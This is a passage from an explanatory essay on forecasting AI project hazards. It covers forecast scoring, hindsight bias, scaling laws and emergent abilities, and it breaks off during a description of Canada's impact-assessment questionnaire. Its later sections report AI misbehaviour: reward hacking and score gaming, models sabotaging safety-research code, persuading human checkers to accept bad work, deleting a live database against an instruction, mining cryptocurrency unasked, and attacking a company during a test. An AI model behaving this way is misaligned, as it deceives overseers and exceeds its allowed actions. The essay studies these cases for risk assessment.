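# Forecasting an AI project's hazards before any model exists

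## What a hazard forecast is and how to score one

A hazard forecast is a written judgment, made before an AI model exists, of whether the finished system could hurt people and how badly. Backers, funders and regulators work from it when a team proposes a project and asks for money or permission. The proposal sets out what the team wants to build, for whom, with which data and by what method, but there is no model to test yet. The judgment has to be made this early because stopping a project gets harder once money has gone into it. A forecast may fill a long report or a single box on a grant form.

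In principle, people can test hazard forecasts as they test weather forecasts, by recording what the forecaster expected and later comparing it with what happened. The comparison is hard because someone has to decide what counts as having predicted a harm, and how to score forecasts of harms that never happened because the warning worked.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a property of a system or its use that could lead to harm. One example is sycophancy, which is language models' tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. A harm is damage that has actually happened to people, groups, property or institutions. If a patient stops taking a drug because a medical chatbot agreed that it was useless, and falls ill as a result, the illness is a harm. A risk is a possible harm, weighed by its likelihood and severity. The same sycophancy carries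 a much larger risk in a clinic than in a service that recommends films.

Safety engineers make much the same distinctions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an advanced AI system is safe, uses the standard definitions of a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds in its glossary that a hazard leads to a loss only when combined with particular conditions around the system.

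AI policy uses "hazard" in another sense. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), use "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and "AI incident" for an event that did. On their usage, a driverless car that runs a red light and hits nobody is a hazard. For an engineer, the hazard is whatever made the car run the light, and the event is a near miss. The engineer's sense is more useful early on, when there are no events to count. Perset and Aranda also point out that development can itself do harm before any release, for instance if a team infringes copyright by training on somebody else's material. Early forecasters can easily overlook this kind of harm.

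The proposal stage is the period before any training or prototype, when a team has only its aims, intended users, planned data and methods. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new AI products with past incidents. It describes each product by eight features, including the technology, the field of use, the setting, the users and the type of output. A team can fill in most of these on its first day. After 21 people familiar with AI tried the tool, the researchers used their comments to add 13 more features, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the legal regime. Several of these depend on decisions that a team has not yet made at the proposal stage.

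| Moment | What people know by then | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Aims, intended users, setting, planned data and method | Any behaviour to observe |
| Trained model | Test results, including the failures testers thought to look for | Real users, and the staff and software around the model |
| Limited release | Complaints, near misses and odd uses in a small group | Rare failures, slow effects, people who set out to do damage |
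| Wide use | Incidents, lawsuits, differences between groups of users | Harms that nobody reports or traces back to the system |

Reward hacking is one example of what the top row leaves out. A proposal can name the goal that training will reward, but whether the trained system will score well in ways its designers did not intend depends on a model that does not exist yet.

Several kinds of exercise can produce a forecast. An ex ante impact assessment is a structured written forecast of a project's effects on people, which a team makes before the project goes ahead or is put into use. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each step of a process can fail and then score each failure for priority. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, analysts look for hazards by examining how the control of a whole system, including the people in it, can become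 unsafe. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, so the testing can't start until there is a system to test. The red-team scope, which sets out the harms, users and situations the testers will try, is also a forecast and can be decided before the system exists.

### Recall and precision

In an invented example, a proposal for a hiring tool forecasts 20 harms. Over the following years 12 harms occur, 8 of which were forecast. Recall is the share of the harms that occurred that were forecast, here 8 of 12. Precision is the share of forecast harms that occurred, here 8 of 20.

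Recall = 8 ÷ 12 = 67%

Precision = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

The team missed four harms, and twelve of its warnings did not come true. A team can easily improve either recall or precision at the expense of the other. If this team had padded its list to 100 warnings and caught two more harms that way, recall would have risen to 83% and precision would have dropped to 10%. Whoever had to act on that list would have faced 90 false warnings mixed in with 10 correct ones.

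Ergonomists have scored lists of predicted failures in this way since at least the 1990s. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked students to predict the mistakes people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, then compared the predictions with 75 purchases by customers who did not know they were being watched. The customers made nine kinds of error. Students who used either of two structured methods, SHERPA or TAFEI, predicted more of them than students who had only a general classification of human error. Beginners who used SHERPA also raised more false alarms, and Stanton and Baber worried that "crying wolf" would make the method lose credibility. In their earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground, an expert using SHERPA predicted 12 kinds of error, of which 9 occurred, a precision of 75%. The expert forecast made with TAFEI listed 10 errors,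 all of which occurred.

A ticket machine is an easy case, though. In the Underground study, 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 transactions and no new ones appeared after 75, so the researchers could treat their list of errors as complete. For the vending machine, they could even estimate the number of correct rejections, which are errors that nobody predicted and that did not happen, by subtracting from a theoretical maximum. No one can give a maximum for the harms an AI system might do, but recall and precision can be calculated without one.

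They do need a count of the harms that occurred. For AI, that count usually comes from an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Editorial policy partly determines what gets counted. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that this database, one of the main ones, accepts "near harm" events, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The same forecast's recall would change if near misses were left out or if the count stopped on a different date.

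A team that sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe is right to list it, even though the entry will be a false alarm 19 times in 20 if the estimate is correct. Low precision is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of rare, severe hazards unless we also check the probabilities the team assigned to them.

### Why a vague entry scores well

Suppose three of the four harms missed in the invented hiring tool example were that the tool ranked women lower because it had learned from past hiring, that its speech software mistranscribed regional accents, and that it marked applicants down for gaps in employment, which disadvantaged people who had cared for relatives. If the team had added "bias" to its list, a lenient scorer would have credited it with all three. Recall would have risen from 67% to 92%, and precision would have risen slightly, from 8 entries in 20 to 9 in 21. But the team would have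 learned nothing new. The faults need different repairs (other training examples, more speech recordings and one fewer variable), and the word "bias" doesn't indicate any of them.

The effect is large in real documents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents that involved companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These companies must disclose in their filings the risks that matter to investors, and the researchers checked whether the filings before and after each incident named its type of risk. With risks sorted into 24 types, the filings covered 845 of the incidents, or 44%. With seven broad domains, the same filings covered 997, or 52%. When any mention of any AI harm counted, they covered 1,352, or 71%.

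Loose matching inflates a forecast's score most where the forecast is weakest. With matching by the 24 types, 98% of harms to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power went undisclosed. With matching by the seven domains, the figure fell to 58%, partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem.

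Even the strict version gave credit easily. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model reread 94 of the matched cases. It classed 46 of the passages as specific to the kind of system involved, 43 as general remarks about the company's AI and 5 as mismatches. A second model gave similar counts. In one of the hits, Microsoft's annual report of August 2018 included the sentence "Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." In November 2018, Microsoft's face-analysis service was reported to read more negative emotions into the faces of Black basketball players than of white ones. Microsoft had disclosed the risk on paper, but no engineer could have found the fault from that sentence. Unlike project proposals, filings are written for investors, often about products already on sale, so these figures measure how loose matching affects a score and are weak evidence of how well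 project teams foresee hazards.

Fair scoring therefore requires a hit to name both the right kind of harm and the right mechanism, the route by which the system hurts someone. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts the mechanisms in real incidents into six types. The intentional ones are systems built to do harm, attacks on AI systems, and deliberate misuse. The unintentional ones are failures of the AI itself, failures of the people overseeing it, and integration harm, which is an unintended consequence of putting a system into a particular setting. Security measures may help against misuse and attacks but don't prevent integration harm, so a team that names the right harm but the wrong mechanism may spend its safety budget on the wrong safeguards.

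Severity matters for the same reason. In one example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) grades biased output from a language model as "critical", because discriminatory harm might injure several people physically or mentally. A garbled interview transcript would probably rate lower, but "bias" covers both. It also matters who is hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents in the category of system safety and failure, the matching passages named only the company as the injured party, so a reader could not tell from them whom to protect.

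### Five outcomes

Once a score takes in mechanism, severity and victims, "hit" and "miss" are too coarse. Five outcomes cover the ground:

- Foreseen and reduced: the team listed the harm and acted, and the harm then stayed away or came out smaller.
- Foreseen and set aside: a warning reached the team, and the project went ahead without acting on it.
- Foreseen in kind but not in mechanism or scale: the team had the right heading and the wrong route, or expected a handful of victims where there were thousands.
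- Missed by the team though known to others: the knowledge existed, perhaps in a journal or among the people the system would affect, and nobody on the project had it.
- Unforeseen by anyone on record: no dated document from before the event describes the harm.

Part of this scheme comes from the study of industrial accidents. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes events that nobody knew about, events that others knew about but the analysts did not, and events that the analysts considered but judged too unlikely to matter. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to which Aven contributed, gives an example of a whole profession being wrong. Until about 1960, the accepted view was that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but the experimenters had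 used too little gas.

The same guide treats the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico as a surprising combination of failures. People could foresee a blowout, which is an obvious entry in any risk analysis of an oil well, but they did not foresee how several failures would together cause this one. The crew misjudged pressure tests and failed to notice fluid entering the well, the diverter could not carry off the gas, and the cutting valve failed to seal the well.

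Aven calls all three sorts of surprise "black swans". Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would keep the term for events that nobody knew about, because they think the wider use leads to bad risk management. They have a point, since a board that dismissed a warning could excuse itself by calling the event a black swan.

The right fix depends on this distinction. If a team didn't know about a hazard, it needs to read more widely and talk to more people. If it was warned and carried on, more reading won't help, and the fix has to come from whoever had the power to say no. If nobody foresaw the harm, the team needs safeguards such as a slow release and a way to withdraw the system.

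Someone has predicted almost everything in general terms, so a hazard counts as "known to others" only if their prediction meets the same standard of detail as the team's own list. "Unforeseen by anyone on record" is always provisional, because a court case or a leak can reveal a memo that predicted the hazard years later.

### Hindsight, selection and prevention

People assign these outcomes afterwards, and knowing what happened changes their judgment. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on 76 Stanford students with a story about a drawbridge. Some students acted as a planning committee and decided whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, in case ice or debris caught under it and caused a flood. The others acted as jurors after the city had declined and a flood had happened. The evidence and the decision rule were practically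 identical for both groups. Under the rule, the city should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the loss. An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1,000,000 in damage, so the city should pay for the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

Among the students who did not know how the story ended, 24% wanted the city to hire the operator. Among the jurors, who did know, 57% held that it should have hired one. The judge had warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events might have gone, but this made little difference. 56% of them found the city liable, against 58% of the other jurors. In the story, the city's own disaster commission had described the flood hazard in a memorandum, so the harm was foreseen and set aside. Most of those who did not know the ending thought that setting it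 aside was reasonable, so classing a harm this way does not by itself show that anyone was at fault.

The experiment cannot show which group judged the bridge correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underrate whatever has not happened yet. There is also a reasonable case for learning from outcomes, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, faults courts for not weighing them systematically. For example, suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, an average of 11%. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure ten times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 18%. The engineer has learned something true about the bridge, but the city did not know it in the autumn. A fair score of the city's forecast therefore has to rely on documents whose dates show what it knew at the time.

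Selection introduces bias earlier, when researchers decide which cases to look at. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so over-represents incidents that grab attention. Some harms, such as the effect on education of relying too heavily on AI, never take the form of an incident. A forecaster who correctly warned of such a slow harm may be scored as having raised a false alarm. Companies do little to fill the gap, having reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the sample that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

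Case studies of famous failures have a worse version of the problem. If 100 projects each have a memo warning of disaster and five end in disaster, a historian who studies only those five will find a correct warning every time and conclude that the warnings were excellent. Their precision across all 100 projects was 5%, but the historian never sees the other 95 memos because nobody holds an inquiry into a project that went well.

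Preventing harms can make a good forecast score badly. In the invented hiring tool example, twelve warnings came to nothing. Suppose six of those harms would have happened if the team had not read its list and fixed the causes. Without the fixes, 18 harms would have occurred, 14 of them on the list, for a recall of 78% and a precision of 70%. Because the team acted on its forecast, the measured recall and precision are only 67% and 40%.

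The drawbridge case has the same problem. If the city had hired an operator who raised the bridge in time, there would have been no flood, and the city would have had only a yearly bill for someone to sit in a booth and watch the river. In one version of the trial, the city's lawyer asked the jurors to imagine that waste.

Prevented harms sometimes leave evidence. A near miss can show that a hazard was real even though nobody got hurt. A baseline measured before a precaution is taken helps more, because later results can be compared with it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, which had fewer injuries after their operators were required to report on safety to investors, and other work in which AI providers narrowed error gaps in their systems after an independent audit exposed them. A project at the proposal stage has no baseline because its system has never run. The closest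 substitute is a similar project whose team skipped the precaution, if one exists and somebody kept records.

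## What theory says can be known before training

A team that has never run its system has little evidence about its hazards. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that every new technology starts out in this position. A government needs to know what harm a technology does before it can justify restricting it, but in the early years nobody knows, because the harm depends on how people will come to use the technology. By the time the harm is clear, firms and cities have organized themselves around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. People now call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

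To show how hard it is to foresee a technology's harms early on, Collingridge cited a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He used lead in petrol to show how hard a technology is to change later. Car makers had designed engines around the higher octane that lead gave, so removing the lead meant changing engines and refineries together.

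### Replies to the dilemma

People did foresee the harm from leaded petrol, though. In 1925, two years after it went on sale, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. The European Environment Agency collected similar cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), including that of Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain these harms, which belong under "foreseen and set aside".

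Such collections favour warnings that came true. In the agency's second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They judged that regulators had acted against a nonexistent hazard in only four. This weakens the critics' case, but because the critics chose the examples, it does not show how often early warnings in general prove correct.

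Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, and to prefer technologies whose faults they could find early and undo cheaply. Software suits this advice better than power stations do. For example, OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering version of its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. How reversible an AI project will be therefore depends heavily on its release plan, which developers can already describe in the proposal.

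Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010) argued instead that an assessor can examine a technology's purposes before its consequences are known. For example, a proposal for software that picks out protesters' faces for the police reveals a hazard in its stated purpose. This approach works for harms that follow from the aim, but it helps much less with a medical chatbot whose aim nobody objects to.

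*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) goes further than Collingridge, arguing that risk-based AI rules wrongly assume that people can list the risks in advance, when companies, users and markets keep adapting to one another and to the rules. The evidence comes from research on why engineering students drop out of university, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The point about adaptation is a good one, and it matters for the rules discussed below that start at a fixed amount of computing power. But the general claim is too strong, because developers have forecast at least one property of large models very accurately.

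### What developers can calculate

That property is the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means a lower loss: with natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave a 90% chance has a loss of 0.11.

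In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase computing power, data and model size. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast made with one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The curve L = aC^b + c relates a model's final loss, L, to the computing power used in training, C. Engineers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as C grows, and c is the loss that remains however large C gets, since some of any text is unpredictable. To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at partial results, and the final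 loss was very close to the prediction.

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss, so OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. The formula was:

mean of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In an invented example, GPT-4's computing power is 1, a model with 1/100,000 of that averages 4 on the left-hand side, and a model with 1/1,000 averages 2. The typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) is e^−4, or about 2%, for the first model and e^−2, or 14%, for the second. A hundredfold increase in computing power halves the average, so k is about 0.15. GPT-4 has 1,000 times the computing power of the second model, which divides the average by 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8. That gives 0.71, which is α, and a forecast pass rate of e^−0.71,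 or 49%.

OpenAI fitted the real curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted results only for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's performance was very close to the forecast. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 fell short of its forecast on the easiest group.

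This dated forecast of a useful ability succeeded, but the method would leave out a dangerous ability that small models never show. The method uses the logarithm of the solve rate, and zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that each of the smaller models solved at least once in a large number of tries. The forecast also covered average performance over a group of problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

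The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes one such reversal. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, ignoring whether it paid off. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got bigger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

The forecast also depended on having already trained small models. A laboratory with a family of earlier models can forecast the next one while still planning it, but a newcomer with only a proposal has no data to fit. Training small models to get that data would take the newcomer past the proposal stage.

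### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

Developers still forecast this way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a scaling law describes one training recipe, and engineers keep changing the recipe. Some changes do little in small models and a lot in large ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example with made-up figures, in which a new design saves roughly a tenth of the computing power in a small run and three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times as large. A team that tested the design only at small scale might reject it, or keep it and be surprised by how much it saves in a large run.

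Trends over time have held up worse than scaling laws. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected a year to pass before an improvement that then took less than two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a fault in the measurement because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, but Mowshowitz doubts that there is one.

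Abilities began to improve faster at an earlier date, and for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in that period.

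Even a correct forecast of loss does not establish what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. His forecast gives a narrow range for loss but is otherwise so vague that almost any impressive result would fulfil it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's coding forecast is a small, partial exception.

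### Planned computing power as a proxy for hazard

Computing power is one of the few quantities a proposal can specify, and lawmakers have relied on it heavily. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that new AI rules around the world were largely based on the assumption that more advanced abilities would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

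Kaplan's post gives good reasons to distrust a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Kaplan also thinks that better algorithms might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever crossing 10^26 in a single run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. The fullest account of the argument is in Chinese, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the news outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

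Loss is a better guide than computing power, since it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger machines, but it misses whatever happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers reward a model for answers or actions that score well. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both give the figures:

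| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the stronger model. Kaplan says, in effect, that loss puts a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

Capability is only a loose guide to hazard. Anthropic put four models through the same round of later training and had an automated audit score them for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what their developers intended. 机器之心 reports scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. A regulator who assumed that more computing power meant more of this hazard would have ranked the models backwards. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary,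 partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. For misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm on purpose, the larger models could easily be more hazardous, because a stronger model is more useful to a criminal.

### Abilities that seem to jump

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, contrasts a model's loss, which falls smoothly with scale, with its abilities, which are unpredictable. Its clearest example is GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. A forecaster who had seen only the small versions would have had no reason to expect 80%.

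Ganguli and colleagues also pointed to uses that no developer had in mind. They gave their language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked which would reoffend. The models could predict this to some extent, and their errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Nobody had proposed a sentencing tool, so an assessment of the proposal would not have looked for faults in one.

Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a five-digit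 answer earns credit only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on each digit then produces a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, one that does so 80% of the time scores 33%, and one that does so 95% of the time scores 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, most of the jump disappeared.

This is a good argument about measurement, but it is less reassuring about hazards. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so the forecaster needs to know when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. That requires measuring the underlying skill in advance and knowing how many steps must all succeed. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found that some jumps remain under scores that give partial credit. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell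 below a certain value.

Schaeffer and others then asked why benchmark scores remain hard to predict if the jumps are partly an illusion. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and traces much of the difficulty to the probabilities models give the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It picks that option if the three wrong ones get 25%, 25% and 20%, but picks a wrong one if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability is spread over the wrong options as well as how much goes to the right one.

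Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear sooner, and used the shift to predict when it would appear without that training. In their best cases, this worked for models with up to four times the computing power. That is useful warning for a laboratory partway through a series of models, though GPT-4's coding forecast covered a thousandfold increase in computing power. Other methods predict scores directly from computing power or release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested some of these methods on past models.

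All of these methods concern a model's performance on a fixed test. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, because what a system can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it. People other than the developer do much of this after release.

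### Dispositions

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. There is no scaling law that a proposal could use to predict dispositions, and one experiment in 2025 surprised specialists.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and some gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

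In comparison runs, training on safe code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough, and the effect seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant deceiving its user.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results from experiments of this kind, with the real results mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the admiring mentions of Hitler. These ratings cannot be scored as a forecast, because they were collected after the experiment and are not probabilities. But recognising a result on a list is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, so if specialists found the outcome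 implausible when they read it, a project team writing a hazard list in 2024 would almost certainly have left it out.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in training much closer to a company's normal practice. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior. Within a year, a hazard that no one on record had foreseen had become one that any team can look up, along with a partial remedy, so a team writing a forecast now has no excuse for missing it.

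### How the 2016 predictions turned out

The cheating in that experiment is reward hacking, which researchers had warned about long before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, came out in 2016, four years before GPT-3. It described five ways in which AI systems might cause accidents, including reward hacking, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

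| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The system damages something that its goal left out | It knocks over a vase to finish sooner |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well by a route its designers did not intend | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check enough of its work | It handles a lost phone like a sweet wrapper |
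| Safe exploration | The system does damage while trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses office methods on a factory floor |

Reward hacking has the strongest record. By the end of 2016, OpenAI had described a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% higher than human players without ever finishing the race. In 2025, METR found OpenAI's o3 model gaming the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of separate task environments, and Kaplan warns, according to 机器之心, that under intensive training a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in general.

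The oversight problem has also appeared much as described. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval and found that the models got better at persuading people without getting better at the work. After this training, human checkers accepted bad answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

Distributional shift is common. John Zech and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it did significantly worse on images from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The evidence for side effects is more anecdotal. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. This resembles the robot breaking the vase, although the agent, unlike the robot, had also ignored an instruction.

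Safe exploration was the slowest to appear, probably because language models did most of their early learning from stored text, where mistakes do no damage. It became more pressing once developers began training agents that act on real computers. The developers of ROME, a coding agent from a group linked to Alibaba, reported that during reinforcement learning the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either.

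All five problems have occurred, so the 2016 list has a precision of 100% on a generous count. It was also more useful than an entry like "bias" would have been, because Amodei and colleagues described specific routes to reward hacking. In one, a measure stops tracking the real goal once a system optimizes it heavily. In another, a system tampers with whatever computes its reward. An engineer could have designed tests from those descriptions.

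However, the result is weaker evidence for pure reasoning than it seems. Amodei and colleagues already had examples of reward hacking to work from, including an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Distributional shift was already an established research field. They gave no dates or probabilities, so their list could hardly fail given enough time. People also still read the paper partly because it turned out well, which is the same selection effect as in the example of the historian's 100 memos.

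"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" omits many AI hazards, partly because Amodei and colleagues chose to cover accidents and not misuse. It also has no entry for models that invent facts in fluent prose, or for narrow training that makes a model behave worse in general. The robot in the paper had a single task and a reward, and a system that talks to millions of people about all kinds of subjects can fail in other ways.

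Even for hazards that theorists did name, knowing the class of hazard has not been enough to predict particular cases. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent on a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Oxford engineer Philip Torr told Scientific American that the attack showed the familiar problem of misspecified goals, and also called it an "unforeseen eventuality" (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

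## Impact assessments checked against outcomes

An ex ante impact assessment describes what could go wrong with a particular system, both for the office that will run it and for the people it will affect. Governments, a university and a large AI conference have required these assessments, so there is a written record to compare with later events, but hardly anyone has made that comparison for AI. Researchers have made it several times for environmental impact assessments, which the United States began to require in 1970, and their results depend heavily on how they counted.

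### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they plan to automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

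| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

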